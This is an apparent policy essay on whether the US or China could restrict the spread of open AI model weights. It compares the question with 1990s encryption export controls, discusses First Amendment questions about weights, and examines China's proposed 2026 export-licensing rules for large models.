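Only a restriction on publishing a model's weights could keep them from becoming available to everyone. The US government could impose one on Meta but not on Moonshot, which publishes from China. Its main leverage over Moonshot is the supply of chips.

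Removing files from websites is the least effective restriction. Meta tried it with LLaMA in 2023 and failed. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. K3's size, 1.4 terabytes, is only a minor obstacle, because a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in a little over three hours.

Cloud companies are a more promising target for very large models, since few people own 18 H100s. These companies know which models they sell. Zhipu offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, for example, and Amazon could remove them in a day. But many customers rent the machines and load their own software. To enforce a ban on a model, Amazon would have to inspect what those customers were running, which banks and hospitals would strongly oppose. Controls on cloud companies wouldn't affect the smaller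 image models behind most sexual deepfakes, because those run on a home computer.

A ban on commercial use would work well against large companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, but didn't penalise people who went on using it. A similar rule for Chinese models would reduce their market share but do much less to prevent misuse, because a licensing rule won't deter someone who plans to break into a hospital's computers. A less scrupulous start-up could also retrain K3 a little, rename it and sell access without showing anyone the weights.

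### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from spreading abroad. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In practice, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits.

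A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found such a key by trial and error in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The 128-bit keys in the American version of Netscape's browser had 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values, so the same attack on them was hopeless.

Strong encryption had already spread abroad by then. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann had written PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread over the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

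The rules also had a gap, because they covered software but not books. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe legally scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

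Three people asked the courts whether the government could restrict the publication of code. Karn lost in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on his speech, but it withdrew the ruling that autumn to rehear the case and never issued a new one. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether the export rules were still lawful.

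By then the government had mostly given up restricting encryption exports. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most consumer encryption after a single review, and anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government. The court cases had added to the pressure for this change, as had American companies that were losing sales. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

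The controls left ordinary people outside North America using browsers with weak encryption for most of the decade, even though anyone determined enough could get PGP. In 2015, 15 years after the rules ended, many websites still accepted the old weak keys, and researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Restrictions on weights might last longer than restrictions on encryption, because a good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but training a model like K3 takes thousands of chips. Once someone published the weights, though, the restrictions would fail just as quickly. Publication may also do more harm, because a model good at hacking can help attackers as much as defenders, while strong encryption mainly protects its users.

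### Are weights speech?

Junger and Bernstein could argue that their programs were speech because people read and write source code. But nobody reads weights, and a reader would learn nothing from K3's 2.8 trillion of them. A training program produced them, so they don't express anyone's ideas in the way that an essay or a program does.

Researchers can reasonably reply that they publish weights to communicate a result, and that other researchers learn from examining them, but a court may still allow restrictions. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could apply the same reasoning to weights that help people build cyberweapons.

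Moonshot, as a foreign company publishing from abroad, would have little claim to First Amendment protection, but its American users might have a better one. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad, because Americans have a right to receive information. In January 2025, however, the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, citing the danger that China would collect data about Americans. That reasoning applies to a Chinese chatbot on a Chinese server, but not to weights that an American company runs on its own machines, because those machines need not send any data to China.

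No court has settled the question. A narrow rule about dangerous abilities would probably stand a better chance in court than a ban on every model from one country, because the government could more easily show what harm it was preventing.

### What China proposes to control

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before offering people on the mainland a generative service capable of influencing public opinion. The rules cover services, so a laboratory that only posts weights for foreign developers doesn't fall under them.

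On 16 October 2026 the government also moved to restrict exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports.

A few of these exports would be forbidden outright, including software that uses AI to generate malicious code and models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Others would need a licence, including AI systems that are very good at finding software flaws. The most important item for open weights is the core technology of large models, which includes their weights, source code and architecture. It would need a licence if the model met one of three tests:

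- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

Published accounts differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times, using a Bloomberg report, describes models that either were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the top ten. Important data means data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. But the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) treats the three tests as alternatives, any one of which is enough. So do ChinaTalk and *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Akin. The lawyers' reading is more convincing because the draft's exceptions for important data, such as a share of no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, apply only to that test. A developer could qualify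 for an exception and still need a licence because of its model's size.

The first test does not yet apply to any model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. If they grew 3.5-fold a year, they would reach the limit in about 15 months (ln 5 / ln 3.5 ≈ 1.3 years). A chip shortage could make that take much longer.

The second test already covers models as large as K3. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and others to exceed 2 trillion parameters too, but notes that developers could avoid the test by building slightly smaller models. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which the test would clearly cover.

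The ranking test is the vaguest. It would cover models in the top ten for overall performance, but also for such things as safety, training efficiency or how often people use them, and MOFCOM doesn't name a ranking. A model that was popular or efficient to train might qualify without being especially capable. Unlike the other two tests, this one depends on the model's ranking at the time of export, according to Akin, so a refusal would in effect delay the export of a leading model. A developer refused a licence in January might need none in June if ten better models had appeared by then.

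### Which exports need a licence

The draft treats a model differently depending on how it leaves the country. The table shows how the ministry's explanation, as reported by Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, applies to a model that meets one of the three tests.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | No export licence |
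| By downloading weights that are already public | No export licence |
| When the developer first publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| By running a private copy on their own servers | Ordinary licence |

K3's weights have been public since July, so the draft would not restrict them. Moonshot would need a licence to publish K3's successor, though MOFCOM says officials would approve such releases almost as soon as a company reported them. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rules are issued.

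In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether automatic licences will be just extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. They could easily start as paperwork and become a means of control, because once every large release needs a licence, officials can slow down releases they dislike without passing another law.

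One part of the policy, already in force since 16 October, requires companies to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies. This applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of its owner, and MOFCOM can add other cases. Exporters must decide for themselves whether they are covered, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers to journalists. Registration is not a licence, and the ministry says it requires registration to learn what companies are exporting and guard against risks.

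On 22 October a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters or 10^26 operations. It may have registered because of the ranking test or an unreleased model, or just to be safe.

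The public comment period closed on 15 November. Soon afterwards, the state-run Global Times defended the plan in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) as a routine revision that leaves most AI technology free to export. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the plan a proposal, so final rules had probably not been issued by then.

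### If China stops giving weights away

Chinese developers supply most of the strongest open-weight models. Xie (2026) reports in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态！累计下载量突破100亿次* that Chinese models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total. That exceeds the world's population, so many must be repeat or automated downloads, but the models have clearly spread very widely, and no Chinese rule could recall the copies.

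Suppose Beijing refused every licence for new models from January 2027. The best Chinese weights available abroad would then be those of December 2026, and they would fall another month behind for each month the refusals lasted. But American and European companies could publish better weights, and might find more customers if Chinese competition disappeared. The restriction's effect would therefore depend on how good the best of those weights were.

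Beijing has good reasons not to go that far. ChinaTalk argues that openness has earned Chinese companies trust, users and a strong position against American rivals, though it has reduced their revenue. But the draft pushes them towards selling access instead. A Chinese government plan for trade in services, summarised in late November in etnet's *《中國要聞》服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布*, also encourages AI companies to sell services abroad while guarding against the loss of technology.

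If China restricted open weights, foreign customers would lose much of what made Chinese models attractive. An Indian bank that rents a Chinese model through an API has to send its data to someone else's servers, and can lose access overnight if either government objects. A Chinese restriction would give supporters of a ban in Washington part of what they want, but it could also leave Americans using chatbots hosted in China. American officials who worry about Chinese spying should prefer open weights that run on servers in the United States.

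The supply of Chinese weights may slow even if Beijing approves every release. One of VOA's sources suggests that the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad could delay Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Some foreign data centres that already serve companies like these have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

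If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. People who rely on its weights would then be about three months further behind, though those who could switch to another open model would lose less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.
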